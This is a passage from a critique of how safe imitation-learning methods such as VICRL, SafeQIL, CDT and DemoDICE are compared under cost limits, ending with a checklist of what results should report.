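| 25 | VICRL | VICRL, 26.3 |
| 30 | VICRL and SafeQIL | SafeQIL, 27.1 |
| 180 | All five | ICRL with its own settings, 28.4 |

SafeQIL fails when the limit is 25 but ranks first when it is 30. Its return is only 0.8 higher than VICRL's, well within the variation between runs, while its cost is more than five times as high. VICRL is therefore the better choice at either limit.

SafeQIL's average cost of 29.3 also hides differences between its three policies. Given their standard deviation of 8.4, at least one must have averaged 34 or more. An engineer deploys only one policy, so it matters how many of the three meet the limit.

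Averaging over tasks causes similar problems. On the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks, CDT with estimated labels had an average normalised cost of 0.99, just under the limit of 1, and DemoDICE trained on cautious data had 1.02, just over it. Judged by these averages, CDT is safe and DemoDICE is unsafe, but DemoDICE met the limit on five tasks and CDT on four.

### What a comparison should report

A reader needs at least the following information to judge a comparison:

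- **Inputs.** For each method, the demonstrations, reward, practice steps, unsafe examples and cost labels it received, and whether the labels were measured or estimated.
- **Data.** The rule for sorting trajectories, the number of policies or people who produced them, and the range of return and cost in each group.
- **Raw scores.** Return and cost before normalisation, including those of any reference policy and of each method's base algorithm without its safety component.
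- **Tuning.** The settings tried for each method, the results used to choose between them, and whether the final scores come from new training runs.
- **Variation.** The result of every training run, the number of test episodes for each, and the meaning of any ± sign.
- **Violations.** The share of episodes with any violation and the average cost of the worst 10%, as well as the overall average.
- **Cost limits.** The number of training runs that meet each of several limits, chosen before the test.
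- **Robot trials.** The definition of success, the starting positions, the outcome of every run and the rule for stopping.
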